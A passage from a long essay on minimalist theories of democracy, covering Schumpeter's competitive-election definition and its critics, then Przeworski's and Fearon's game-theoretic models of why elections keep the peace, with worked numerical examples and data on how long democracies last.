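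The test is harder to apply when competition exists but is unfair. Schumpeter said that political competition, like competition in business, is never absent and hardly ever perfect. His definition rules out seizing power by force, but not fraud or restraint of competition, because ruling those out would leave an ideal that no country meets. Democracy therefore shades into autocracy "by imperceptible steps". He listed this realism as an advantage, but it weakens the first advantage he listed. Anybody can see that a country has held an election with two candidates, but it is much harder to judge whether the election was free if the government owned the television stations and had imprisoned a third candidate. The definition does not specify how much unfairness is too much.

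The comparison with business also suggests that politics may resemble an oligopoly, a market that a few large sellers dominate. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson made this objection in 1977. Sellers in such a market need not respond closely to what buyers want and can largely decide what is on offer. Schumpeter himself supplied some of the evidence when he compared the way party politicians regulate competition with the practices of a trade association. He also observed that a government and its opposition may tacitly agree to leave an issue alone because it is awkward to handle or might divide their own supporters. Voters who care about that issue can't then punish either party by choosing the other.

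Piano (2025), in *What Is Democracy Beyond Elections*, takes from Mosca and Pareto the broader claim that elections by their nature encourage collusion, because politicians need money and have to cooperate with other powerful people to keep their promises. She argues that reformers can make elections more representative but not more democratic, and that democracy requires majoritarian institutions outside elections to limit the power of the rich.

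Some of the cooperation she describes is harmless. Trading concessions to pass a budget is part of governing, and voters can judge the result. But parties that agree to keep a subject out of the campaign take a choice away from voters. Even such collusion does less damage to Schumpeter's theory than to one in which parties supply what voters want, because he never claimed that they would. Voters in a country with only two serious parties can still remove the government, though if the parties agree on most things, this changes little except who holds office.

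### Removing governments and representing minorities

When Schumpeter said that voters produce a government, he meant to include their power to evict one. He thought they normally have no other control over their leaders, and he saw it as a strength of his theory that it does not assume they do.

Schumpeter complained that politicians who depend on votes judge every bill by its political value, neglect long-term interests and let foreign policy turn into domestic politics. He compared a prime minister to a rider so busy staying in the saddle that he cannot plan his ride, and suggested that the British cabinet may have noticed the danger of war too late in 1914 because it was absorbed in the party struggle. If he is right, the risk of losing office affects what governments do long before an election. Voters may not direct policy, but they have some control over politicians who try to anticipate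 their anger. This control is crude and can make policy worse as well as better.

The last advantage Schumpeter claimed for his theory concerns proportional representation, under which a party with 25 percent of the votes gets about 25 percent of the seats. Supporters argue that a majority cannot represent the whole people, so parliament should reflect every sizeable body of opinion. Schumpeter replied that this argument "collapses because its premises are no longer binding" if the purpose of voting is to accept a leader. Power should then go to whichever person or team has more support than any competitor, so if three parties win 40, 35 and 25 percent of the votes, the first should govern. He also thought that proportional representation might prevent a democracy from producing efficient governments, which would be dangerous in times of stress.

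At most, this shows that Schumpeter's definition does not require proportional representation. The definition still allows it, because voters may elect a parliament that then produces the government, and a proportional parliament can do that. Majority systems also don't always give power to the team with the most support. In the British election of 1951, Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but fewer seats, and the Conservatives took office. Someone who values competition has reasons both for and against proportional representation, since it makes it easier for new parties to enter parliament but can make it harder to evict old ones, which may lose votes and still return to office in a coalition.

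### Who belongs to the people

A competition for the people's vote requires some way of deciding who the people are. Schumpeter (1943), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the British edition of the 1942 book, leaves this to each society. His argument has four steps:

1. Every democracy denies the vote to children, because it considers them unfit to use it.
2. Fitness is a matter of opinion and degree.
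3. A society may sincerely believe that poverty, sex, race or religious dissent makes adults unfit too.
4. Therefore we may reject its beliefs, but we should not call it undemocratic for acting on them.

"Must we not leave it to every *populus* to define himself?" Schumpeter asked. He applied this principle to countries of his own time, including the United States, where southern states often prevented black citizens from voting, and Germany, which denied citizenship to Jews. He even wrote that the Soviet Union was undemocratic because the Bolshevik party lacked internal democracy, and that the party's rule did not in itself make the country undemocratic. The same question applies to Gladstone's victory, since only about three million of the United Kingdom's 35 million inhabitants, all of them men, could vote in 1880.

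Robert Dahl replied in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that this view leaves no way to distinguish democracy from oligarchy. If a hundred generals held free elections among themselves and ruled everybody else by force, they would have defined themselves as the people, and Schumpeter would apparently have to call the country a democracy. Dahl said that a regime can be democratic for its voters without being democratic for everyone who must obey its laws. In those terms, the American South was at most a democracy for white people. He argued that the electorate should include all adults subject to the laws, except temporary visitors and people proved to be mentally incapable. He reasoned that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, and that people without a vote cannot count on others to protect them.

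Dahl admitted that excluding children rests on a judgment of competence, so Schumpeter was right that no democracy avoids such judgments. But children will be able to vote in a few years, whereas a society that denies the vote to women or black people excludes them for life. Schumpeter's argument is also circular. He says that the reasons for an exclusion need only satisfy "the society in question", but black southerners belonged to the society that excluded them and did not accept its reasons. We can say that the society accepted those reasons only if we have already decided that black people's opinions don't count.

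A minimalist can repair the definition by requiring that nearly all adults can vote. The definition is still short, and observers can easily check whether a country meets it. But the repair adds a principle of political equality that Schumpeter deliberately left out and that competition alone does not supply.

### A democracy that persecutes

Just before he discusses the franchise, Schumpeter asks the reader to imagine a country that has decided, by a procedure the reader accepts as democratic, to persecute Christians, burn witches and slaughter Jews. He says nobody should approve of the killings just because people voted for them, then asks whether we would prefer this country's constitution to an undemocratic one that prevented them.

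Schumpeter asked whether readers would prefer a democracy that persecuted Christians, burned witches and slaughtered Jews to an undemocratic government that did not, and he expected most to say no. He concluded that even ardent democrats put some ideals, such as justice and freedom of conscience, above democracy, and that they support democracy because they expect it to protect those ideals. Socialists who think capitalism is worse than witch-hunting, and would abolish it by undemocratic means, also put an ideal above democracy. Schumpeter therefore considered democracy a method, "incapable of being an end in itself".

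Schumpeter gave historical examples to show that such a country could exist. The republic of Geneva burned heretics in Calvin's time. Witch-hunting had deep popular roots, and he thought the Empress Maria Theresa moved against it so cautiously that she must have known she was opposing her people's will. He also said that medieval Jews owed their survival to the Church and to princes, who protected them from popular hatred. His account of princes is selective, since Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and Ferdinand and Isabella expelled them from Spain in 1492. History gives little reason to prefer autocrats in general when it comes to persecution, though the thought experiment requires only one possible case in which the autocrat would behave better.

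Choosing the autocrat in that case would show that democracy is not the highest value, but not that it is valuable only for its results. Someone can value keeping promises for its own sake and still break one to save a life. Likewise, someone can believe that people are entitled to a say in their government, whatever they do with it, and still believe that preventing a massacre matters more. Schumpeter conceded that a method could, as a matter of logic, be an ultimate value, but he thought it more natural, when a majority behaves criminally, to speak of "the rabble instead of the people" and fight it by every available means.

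Dahl would also question whether the imaginary country is fully democratic. People whom the majority kills or imprisons can no longer speak or vote, so the majority has destroyed the political equality that the democratic process requires. This reply applies less well to persecution that leaves its victims free to vote and campaign, such as a ban on one religion's services, than it does to massacre. Schumpeter could not easily use it in either case, because he lets the majority decide who belongs to the people.

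### Conditions for success

Since Schumpeter thought that the value of democracy depends on circumstances, he tried to say which ones it needs. He counts the method as successful if it keeps reproducing itself without forcing anyone to resort to undemocratic methods, and if it handles problems in ways that all politically important interests accept in the long run. For large industrial countries, he set four conditions:

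- Politicians must be of good enough quality. He thought the only effective guarantee was a social class that goes into politics as a matter of course and is neither closed to outsiders nor too easy to enter.
- Politicians must not really decide too much. Parliament can decide whether to have a criminal code and settle a few disputed points, such as whether certain practices of trade unions are crimes, but should leave the rest to specialists.
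- The country needs a well-trained civil service, with its own traditions, that is strong enough to guide ministers and, if necessary, instruct them.
- Everyone must practise "democratic self-control". Voters must resist "the crook and the crank", opposition parties must not try to bring down the government at every opportunity, and people must tolerate attacks on their most cherished ideals.

Schumpeter added that democracy works to full advantage only if nearly all important interests agree on the basic structure of society. He had rejected the idea of a common good that settles every question, but this condition brings back a modest version of it, because citizens must still agree on enough to keep their quarrels within limits.

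The evidence for the first condition is thin. Schumpeter thought only England fully met it, and his main example of failure was the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1918 and 1933. He found its politicians honest but mostly substandard. But Weimar also faced a lost war, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, and he granted that it failed for many reasons.

The second and third conditions create a different difficulty. Schumpeter pointed out that a state can run many things without letting politicians decide them, such as the courts, the Bank of England before 1914 and the American commission that regulated the railways. This may well improve decisions. But the more a country relies on such bodies, the less power its politicians gain by winning votes, and by his definition competition for that power makes a country democratic.

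Self-control is the hardest of Schumpeter's conditions to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Voters who put less effort into politics than into a game of bridge must recognise cranks and respect opinions they detest. Schumpeter said this requires a suitable national character, which the democratic method "cannot be relied on to produce".

Schumpeter also asked voters to leave their representatives alone between elections. Once they have elected someone, "political action is his business and not theirs". In 1789 French voters sent deputies to the States-General, the assembly that began the Revolution, with written instructions. Modern constitutions reject that practice. Schumpeter noticed that rejecting it means abandoning the classical doctrine, since a people that really decided issues would naturally instruct its representatives. He thought the principle against instructions should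 also stop voters from "bombarding them with letters and telegrams".

It is reasonable to let a government carry out an unpopular policy long enough to show results. But a ban on letters conflicts with the free discussion that Schumpeter listed among democracy's likely benefits. Politicians would also still fear losing the next election, and they would know less about which decisions put them at risk.

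### Whether taking part educates voters

Critics in the 1960s and 1970s thought Schumpeter had reversed cause and effect, and that voters were careless because they had so little part in governing. The American political scientist Peter Bachrach argued in *The Theory of Democratic Elitism* (1967) that Schumpeter and his successors judged democracy by the governments it produces and ignored what taking part does for citizens. Carole Pateman, a British political theorist, argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that people learn to govern by taking part in decisions, and that for most adults the best place to learn is at work. She cited surveys in which people who had a say in decisions at work felt more able to influence politics.

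Schumpeter's own observations support part of this. He thought people are sensible about matters they are directly responsible for, so giving them more responsibility might make them sensible about more things. But Pateman's surveys can't show that participation made people confident, because confident people may be more likely to get jobs in which they have a say.

John Gastil and colleagues found better evidence in 2002 by studying jurors in Washington State. People who had served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict voted more often afterwards than people whose jury had deadlocked or whose trial had ended early. Jurors have little control over whether a trial ends early, so this comparison is fairer than Pateman's. However, it shows an effect on turnout, not on the quality of anyone's judgment. Voting by itself may teach very little. In an experiment during Quebec's 2007 election,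 Peter Loewen and colleagues offered students money that some of them would receive only if they voted. These students learned hardly any more about politics than the others. This is compatible with Pateman's argument, because she wanted people to share in decisions, not merely vote more often. But it suggests that Schumpeter was right not to expect elections alone to produce the citizens he needed.

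### Did Schumpeter want elites to rule?

John Medearis and Piano argue that Schumpeter was not simply a defender of elite rule, though his request that voters keep out of their representatives' business makes him look like one. Medearis draws on Schumpeter's earlier politics, and Piano on the rest of Schumpeter's book.

In his introduction to Schumpeter's book, the sociologist Richard Swedberg describes Schumpeter as a firm conservative in his early thirties. During the First World War, Schumpeter wrote secret memoranda that he hoped would influence the Austro-Hungarian emperor. He valued democracy only as a means of modernising the empire. In *Democracy in Joseph Schumpeter's Political and Social Thought*, Medearis traces the elite theory to this period, when Schumpeter tried to start a movement for "Tory democracy" among the empire's aristocrats. A few years later he reluctantly accepted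 the Austrian Marxists' view that democratising the economy would lay the foundation for democratic socialism. After moving to America, he saw signs of the same tendency in labour politics and in Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. *Joseph Schumpeter's Two Theories of Democracy* (Medearis 2001) presents the elite theory as a response to that prospect, an account of how elites might restrain democratic change.

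Jacobin's *Why Joseph Schumpeter Hated Democracy* (2020) argues more bluntly that revulsion at organised workers, more than any commitment to science, led Schumpeter to redefine democracy. Even if that was his motive, the definition could still be a good one. His book also only partly fits this account, because he says there that socialism and democracy are compatible, though a democratic socialist country would have to keep politicians out of most economic decisions. That condition fits Medearis's claim that Schumpeter wanted to restrain democracy better than it fits the idea that he simply hated it.

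In her paper on "Schumpeterianism", Piano takes much of her evidence of Schumpeter's disdain for politicians from his history of socialist parties. He described French parliamentary politics as a parlour game and thought French workers had good reason to despise it. He called Bismarck's attempt to suppress the German socialists by force a fatal mistake. He praised Ramsay MacDonald, Britain's first Labour prime minister, but remarked that many people mistook MacDonald's sense of responsibility for cowardice. Piano infers that Schumpeter never considered competition for leadership an ideal and was only giving an honest description of what people in liberal countries call democracy.

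She is right that Schumpeter did not revere politicians, but he may have thought the alternatives were worse. He remarked that a successful candidate has at least learned to handle people, and that the climb to national office does something to stop "the moron or the windbag". He also noted that the elected generals of the Roman Republic did remarkably well on the whole. He never proposed to remedy leaders' failings by giving voters more power. These passages suggest that he defended elected elites while expecting rather little from them.

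Jackson summarises Piano's later book, *Democratic Elitism*, as arguing that Schumpeter equated democracy with elections to lower expectations of popular participation, and used irony to provoke a decaying ruling class into reforming itself. Piano now stresses Schumpeter's fear of autocratic and totalitarian government, whereas Medearis stresses his fear of democratic socialism. Schumpeter could easily have feared both. But if he worried more about dictatorship, his case for elections has an obvious gap, because he says that a stable democracy needs parties that accept defeat without explaining why a party strong enough to keep power by force would give it up.

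## Przeworski's argument that elections keep the peace

Przeworski tries to fill this gap in Schumpeter's case for elections. In his 1999 essay, he judges democracy by a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Popper's standard

Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, asked how to set up a state "so that bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed". He thought philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. In an earlier essay, printed in Der Spiegel (1987), he divided all states into those whose people can remove a government without bloodshed and those whose people can't. By this test, Denmark was a democracy although it had a queen, and the German Democratic Republic was not one, despite its name.

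Popper thought majority vote was the best method anyone had invented for dismissing rulers, though he did not think majorities are usually right. He defended democracy because he was certain that dictatorship is evil, and he thought the goodness of democracy was open to doubt. This gave him an answer to the old puzzle of whether a people may vote to set up a dictator. Someone who wants rulers to remain removable can say that no majority is entitled to give that up, whereas it is hard to explain why the people may not do so if they have a right to rule.

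In *Liberalism* (1927), the economist Ludwig von Mises had already praised elections for preventing civil war. But he thought they also adapt the government to the wishes of the governed. Popper kept the idea that elections allow governments to be removed peacefully but dropped the idea that the people rule, and Przeworski does the same.

Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* objects that Popper's definition does not help when voters remove the politicians who believe in democracy. Their successors may never hold another election. A constitution can declare that a majority may dismiss the government, but the government still has to give up power. Popper needs an explanation of why people who command soldiers would follow this rule. Przeworski offers one that does not require anybody to believe in democracy.

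### Government by coin toss

Przeworski imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin, not necessarily a fair one. On heads the incumbents stay, and on tails they leave. The winners occupy the presidential palace, take as much for themselves and their supporters as the constitution allows, and toss the same coin again when their term ends. The losers stay out of the palace and get what is left.

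Citizens have no influence over a government chosen by coin toss. Nothing it does can improve its chances at the next toss, so it has no electoral reason to behave well. Przeworski chose the coin to rule out this influence entirely. If a country could stay at peace under these rules, its peace would not depend on the government representing anyone or on a vote revealing what the people want.

Przeworski argues that choosing governments by coin toss could keep the peace, because both sides expect to take turns. Losers might gain in the short run by rebelling, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning later and would get enough when they did. Winners might gain by cancelling the next toss, but they would risk a violent response. Przeworski calls the arrangement self-enforcing because neither side needs a court or a foreign power to make it comply.

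Przeworski acknowledges that this picture is unattractive. In *Studying Democracy*, a set of lecture slides, he quotes the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz, who found it disturbing that a "purely mechanical, content-free procedure" could determine what we should do. Przeworski answers that the method lets people process their conflicts "in liberty and peace". The coin argument supports only the claim about peace, since winners who take everything the constitution allows may leave the losers little liberty.

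### The model and a worked example

Przeworski turns this into a simple model. The winner gets a share x of the spoils, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability e. A democratic equilibrium exists if the winner and the loser each expect more from continuing under these rules than from fighting.

He gives no figures, so the ones below are only an illustration. Let W be the value of having just won, L the value of having just lost, and δ the discount factor, which is the weight a party gives to the next term compared with this one. Then:

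- W = x + δ[eW + (1 − e)L]
- L = (1 − x) + δ[(1 − e)W + eL]

Suppose x is 0.7 and δ is 0.9. A party that took everything in every term would get 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the parties fight, each has an even chance of taking everything forever but loses 0.5 either way, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5.

Under elections, the two parties always share the whole 10. Subtracting the equation for L from the equation for W gives the gap between winning and losing, which is (2x − 1) / (1 − δ(2e − 1)). If the coin is fair, the gap is 0.4, so the winner's prospects are worth 5.2 and the loser's 4.8. Both values exceed 4.5, so both sides comply. If the incumbent wins nine times out of ten, the gap grows to about 1.4 and the loser's prospects fall to about 4.3, so the loser rebels. The loser's prospects equal 4.5 when e is 5/6.

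The loser receives 0.3 this term in all of these cases. Only the loser's chance of winning a later election changes, and that determines whether there is peace or war. The chance doesn't have to be fair. In this example, an incumbent who uses state television and public money to win four elections out of five will not provoke a rebellion, although many people would hesitate to call those elections free.

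The loser will put up with a more secure incumbent if less is at stake:

| Winner's share (x) | Highest chance of re-election the loser accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, reach the same general conclusion from a later model. The more a change of government would change policy, the lower the incumbent's chance of winning must be for both sides to respect elections. They add that institutions that moderate what winners do can help keep elections going.

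This is hard to reconcile with some of Popper's practical advice. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" for governments, so he opposed proportional representation, which often leads to coalitions, and preferred a two-party system in which one party governs alone. But a party that governs alone can probably take a larger share, so its opponents need a better chance of winning the next election to accept defeat. Coalitions may therefore make defeat easier to accept, even though they may also make governments harder to remove.

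Przeworski also lets incumbents change the rules, by taking a bigger share or by tilting the next toss. He argues that incumbents will moderate their behaviour to avoid a rebellion if it would do enough damage to both sides. In the example, an incumbent with a share of 0.7 can raise its chance of re-election to at most 83 percent. This limit depends on how much damage fighting would do to the losers. If the damage were 1 instead of 0.5, they would accept 94 percent. Incumbents hold back only as far as their opponents are ready to fight, so opponents who are poor or tired of war will get a worse bargain.

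Assuming an even fight also favors the argument. If the loser had a 60 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5. Losing an election is always worth less than 5 in this model, because the winner gets more than half. Even if the incumbent were certain to lose the next toss, the loser's prospects would be worth only 4.9, so this loser would rebel at any value of e.

### Why the parties do not just divide the spoils

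If both sides know how a war would probably end, they could divide everything in proportion to their strength instead of tossing a coin to decide who governs. One party would run the government permanently and pay the other its share. Przeworski himself raises this objection, which is serious because a party that dislikes risk would prefer a steady half to a gamble on who gets the larger share.

He replies that nobody can write a contract that covers everything a government might have to decide. Whoever holds office decides the rest, and can use that power to grow stronger. Suppose the north and south of a country agree to split their oil revenue equally, with northerners running the government. An earthquake then destroys roads and barracks in both regions. The agreement does not cover earthquakes, so the northerners decide what to rebuild first, and they start with their own barracks. Ten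 years later the north could easily win a war, so it no longer has a reason to hand over half of the oil money. The southerners can foresee this, so they will not accept the agreement.

Przeworski's solution is for the parties to agree on whatever they can specify and let control over everything else change hands. This argument also gives him a reason not to trust a capable autocrat to keep the peace. A dictator may sincerely offer his rivals good terms, but he can't bind himself not to use his position to weaken them.

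An elected government has the same power for a whole term. If office makes its holder stronger, four years may be long enough for the government to make sure it wins the next election or does not need to hold one. The argument therefore works only if terms are short enough, or if other institutions keep the winners from gaining power too quickly. Przeworski accepts something like this at the end of his essay, where he says his minimalist definition does not remove the need to think about institutional design.

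James Fearon, an American political scientist, objects that the trouble with contracts may explain why control should change hands, but not why anybody should vote. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) calls elections "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they are only a randomising device. The parties could instead toss a coin weighted to match each side's chances in a war, or take turns by the calendar.

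### What voting adds to a coin

Przeworski thinks that voting induces people to comply with the result because it "constitutes 'flexing muscles'", showing each side how a war would be likely to go. He is not convinced that voting creates a duty to obey because everyone had a part in it, and he knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. He leaves open the larger question of whether an election gives rulers a right to obedience.

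If everyone is equally strong and equally armed, the side with more voters also has more fighters. Condorcet thought that societies had adopted majority rule for this reason, to give authority to the side with more force. From an election result, the losers learn that they would probably lose a war as well, and the winners learn how many people would resist if they cancelled the next election or took too much. Przeworski recalls Friedrich Engels's description of ballots as "paper stones".

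This gives him a better answer to Fearon than the one about contracts. A coin toss can put the weaker side in office, and a loser with a 60 percent chance of winning a fight will rebel whatever the value of e. If votes reflect fighting strength, the weaker side always loses the election. If that side has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 3.5, and it will tolerate an incumbent who wins up to 98 percent of the time. But a minority that never wins has prospects worth only 3, so it rebels even though it will probably be beaten.

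But knowing who is stronger restrains winners less reliably than losers, because it can tempt winners to finish off the opposition. With a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, they expect 5.5 from fighting and only 5.2 from another toss of a fair coin. They will hold the next election only if they have at least a five-in-six chance of winning it. A close result reduces this danger because both parties learn from it that a fight would be roughly even, and in that case both prefer a fair coin to fighting.

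Przeworski himself points out the argument's main weakness, which is that military strength no longer depends on numbers once war becomes professional and technical. A few thousand soldiers with tanks can defeat a million voters, and vote counts don't measure that kind of strength. He replies that voting still informs everybody about "passions, values, and interests", and so about who would mutiny and against what. That is true to a degree, but a secret ballot doesn't distinguish a voter who would die for her party from one who barely bothered to vote.

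He also says that dictatorships do not generate this information and have to rely on secret police. Leventoğlu (2024), in *Authoritarian Elections*, reports that more than 80 percent of authoritarian regimes now hold elections for a legislature or an executive. This makes Przeworski's contrast too sharp. The results of authoritarian elections may be much less informative than those of free ones, since frightened people hide their opinions and officials invent votes, but a dictator can learn something from a district where his candidate does unexpectedly badly.

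### Elections as a signal for protest

Fearon instead starts by asking why, if rulers hold elections because they fear an uprising, citizens can't use the same threat to get good government directly.

In his model a ruler receives a fixed income each period and decides how much to give to the citizens. They can depose her if enough of them protest, but each of them loses something by protesting. Suppose the income is 100 and the discount factor is again 0.9. A ruler who steals everything gets 100 once and then loses office. A ruler who keeps 10 each period indefinitely gets a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 100. Citizens can therefore get as much as 90 out of her each period without elections, provided they can all see what she does and will all protest if she cheats any of them.

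The arrangement fails when people know only how they themselves are doing. A farmer knows that her own road is full of holes, but she doesn't know whether the ruler has cheated everyone or only her. Fearon proves that if nobody notices a protest until it reaches a certain size, the citizens get nothing in any peaceful equilibrium, because each stays at home expecting the others to do the same.

Elections solve this problem in two ways. First, the election date is public, so if a ruler cancels the vote, everyone sees it and knows that others have seen it too. Second, the vote count combines what millions of people know separately about their own roads and wages. Citizens can then agree to protest if the ruler skips an election or refuses to leave after losing one, and in the model they again get 90.

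Elections also help when citizens cannot distinguish theft from bad luck. Suppose that good policy brings prosperity in four periods out of five, and that each rebellion reduces the citizens' payoff by 10. Without elections, citizens can keep the ruler honest only by overthrowing her whenever times are bad, and their payoff averages at most 55.6 per period. With elections, they vote her out instead, and she leaves because she knows they would rebel if she stayed. Their average payoff rises to 57.6 because they no longer rebel in one period out of five. An honest ruler loses office in bad times under either system. Voters who punish a government for a slump it did not cause may therefore be helping to keep rulers honest, but this argument does not justify punishing a president for something they know he could not control.

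Fearon restores the link between elections and good conduct that Przeworski's coin toss removes, without assuming a collective will. Each of his citizens would like a larger share at the others' expense, and they agree only on what counts as breaking the rules. Even this is more agreement than Przeworski requires, and it may be hard to get in a divided country. Supporters of a governing party that steals an election have to join the protest against it. In the model they do so because a ruler who has cheated others may cheat them next, but real supporters may fear the opposition more than their own leader.

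Fearon regards subtle fraud as the arrangement's critical weakness. A ruler who bans one candidate, buys one newspaper and pads the count in a few districts never gives citizens a clear moment to act together. Election observers may help by providing a public verdict. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's research on Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which foreign observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. The incumbent's first-round vote was almost 6 percent lower on average where they were watching. This is good evidence that observers reduce cheating at the stations they visit, though it can't show that they make rulers leave office.

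He also points to the timing of new democracies. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 countries that became democratic in those years, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that they all reached some necessary level of income in the same four years, and much more plausible that people in one country learned from crowds in another. But the end of the Cold War also changed which governments the great powers were willing to support, so the timing alone does not show that coordination among citizens caused the transitions.

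The published version of the paper, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), partly returns to Przeworski's view. If the governing side commands the soldiers, defeat at the polls may tempt it to use them, and it may not believe promises to compensate it later for stepping down. Parties that can lose now and win later solve this problem, but they weaken voters' control, because a government that expects to return to office in a few years has less to fear from being voted out.

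### Elections where citizens are weak

Many countries hold bitterly fought elections while the government harasses the press and ignores the courts. In 2012, 115 countries scored above 0 on the Polity scale, a measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10, but only 51 of them scored above 8. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, think that neither Przeworski's voters nor Fearon's protesters can explain such countries. They reason that if ordinary people could bring down a government that ignored an election, they could presumably also have secured a free press.

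Their model gives citizens no power. The only threat to a leader comes from other members of the elite, who may stage a coup. The leader can buy them off with money and jobs, but some benefits of office, such as prestige, cannot be shared, so the leader can be better off giving each of them a chance to lead than fighting them.

Agreements to take turns in power run into a problem that Bidner and colleagues call "forgive and forget". Suppose two generals agree to toss a coin for the presidency every five years, and the president loses a toss but refuses to leave. His rival can attempt a coup, which may get him killed, or accept the president's promise to respect the next toss. The rival is better off accepting, so he does. The president can foresee this, so he has no reason to leave when he loses.

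In Bidner and colleagues' model, voters never again elect a leader who has defied an election result. A president who stays on after losing therefore can't credibly promise to hold a proper election in five years, because everyone knows he would lose it. His rival then has nothing to gain by waiting, so a coup becomes a credible threat. The president foresees this and leaves office. Voters have this effect without weapons because they respond to what the president did, which a coin toss can't do.

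This is an ingenious answer to Fearon's complaint that a coin would do just as well. It also fits the evidence that oil wealth tends to support autocracy, since a leader with enough money can buy his rivals' loyalty without offering them a chance at the presidency. Its weakness is that it depends on voters having long memories and on an honest count in a country where nobody can force the government to count honestly. In 2008 Robert Mugabe came second in the first round of Zimbabwe's presidential election, and violence by his supporters drove the leading candidate out of the run-off. In 2013 officials announced that Mugabe had won 61 percent of the vote. His opponents disputed the figure, but he stayed in office for four more years.

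### Patience, unequal force and divided parties

Przeworski's losers have to wait for their turn, but whether they must be patient for elections to keep the peace depends on how war does its damage. With a fair coin, an impatient loser who gives the next term half the weight of this one values all the spoils from now on at 2 and his prospects under elections at 0.8. If fighting does one-off damage of 0.5, as before, it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5, or 0.5, to him, so he still complies. If fighting instead does no one-off damage but destroys a tenth of the economy for good, it is still worth 4.5 to the patient loser, who complies because elections offer him 4.8. But it is worth 0.9 to the impatient loser, more than the 0.8 he expects from elections, so he rebels.

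Patience therefore helps keep the peace when war does lasting damage, but it can encourage rebellion when the harm is immediate and the winner would rule permanently. For example, if the incumbent wins nine times out of ten and fighting causes a one-time loss of 0.5, only a patient loser rebels. Przeworski's argument is most convincing for countries where a war would leave everyone poorer for a generation.

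The assumption of equal strength matters more. Fearon shows in a simplified version of the model that each party's chance of winning elections has to be fairly close to its chance of winning a fight, and the figures used here give a similar result. Suppose one party has a 60 percent chance of winning any fight, and its chance of winning an election doesn't depend on whether it is in office. To accept defeat, this party must expect to win at least 69 percent of later elections, and the weaker party at least 14 percent. Both therefore comply if the stronger party wins between 69 and 86 percent of the time. Peace may require elections that favour the stronger party, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that all votes should count equally.

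The stronger side might also accept losing every election if it kept enough for itself. An army with a 60 percent chance of winning a fight would prefer a guaranteed 56 percent of the spoils, worth 5.6, to a war worth 5.5. Fearon and Francois (2021) argue that constitutional vetoes alone cannot guarantee such a share. The old elite has to keep actual control of income that its opponents can't seize by changing the law. They think that democracy may become established as the army's ability to stage a coup declines, but that clear signs of this decline can prompt the army to stage one while it still can.

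Myanmar looks like an example. Its generals wrote a constitution that gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, and kept large business interests. They let Aung San Suu Kyi's party take office after it won a landslide in 2015. In November 2020 it won by even more, and the army seized power three months later, claiming fraud. The constitution was intact and the generals still controlled their companies, but they may have concluded that they could not defend either for much longer. A general's personal ambition would also explain the timing.

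Finally, the model has only two sides, and each acts as one person. A party may have excellent prospects at the next election while its leader has none, because he is old and expects to go to prison once he leaves office. Soldiers may refuse to fight for a leader who wants to stay, or keep fighting for one who has conceded. Some people may also belong to neither side. After a decade of civil war, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to alternate in the presidency from 1958 to 1974 and to divide public offices equally. The agreement largely stopped the killing between them, which supports Fearon's point that taking turns on a fixed schedule can keep the peace as a coin toss would. In 1970 the official count gave a narrow victory to the Conservative backed by both parties over a former dictator who had campaigned against their agreement. Some of the former dictator's supporters were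 convinced that the government had stolen the election, and they founded a guerrilla movement called M-19, after the date of the vote, 19 April.

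## How often elections have transferred power peacefully

Colombia's two main parties largely stopped killing each other once they agreed to alternate in power, but Colombia is only one case. Measuring how often elections keep the peace requires a record of many elections in many countries, and whoever compiles it has to decide which countries count as democracies.

### Governments that could lose

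In the 1990s Przeworski and three colleagues classified the regimes of 141 countries between 1950 and 1990. They counted a country as a democracy if voters chose the legislature and chose the chief executive either directly or through the legislature, if more than one party competed, and if the government could lose. The last condition is hard to apply because nobody can observe that a government could lose until it does. They classified a country where one party had won every election as a dictatorship until that party lost and left office. They then reclassified the country's earlier years as democratic too, provided the rules had stayed the same.

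Under the alternation rule, Japan counts as a democracy from 1955 to 1993 because the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed throughout, then gave up power. Botswana held regular multiparty elections from its independence in 1966, but it counted as a dictatorship because the same party always won. In 2024 that party won only four seats and the president conceded within two days, so Botswana now counts as having been a democracy for those 58 years, though nobody applying the rule in 2023 could have classified it that way. South Africa can't yet be classified, because the African National Congress lost its majority in 2024 but stayed in government at the head of a coalition.

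The rule can also count countries as democratic too readily. Wahman points out in *The Resilience of Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* that parties that defeat an authoritarian government often have good reasons to keep its institutions, which now work in their favour. A country can therefore change its rulers at an election without becoming much more democratic.

Testing Przeworski's theory raises a further problem. If a country counts as a democracy only after a government has lost an election and left office, it is partly true by definition that governments in democracies leave when they lose. A fair test has to examine what happens after that first transfer of power.

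### Wealth and constitutions

Przeworski reported the expected life of democracies in his 1999 essay. He calculated it as the inverse of the chance that a democracy breaks down in any one year, so if one in eight breaks down each year, the expected life is eight years. Incomes are per head, in 1985 dollars.

| Type of democracy | Expected life | Chance of breakdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $1,000 | 8 years | 12.5% |
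| Income $1,001 to $2,000 | 18 years | 5.6% |
| Presidential | 21 years | 4.8% |
| Parliamentary | 72 years | 1.4% |

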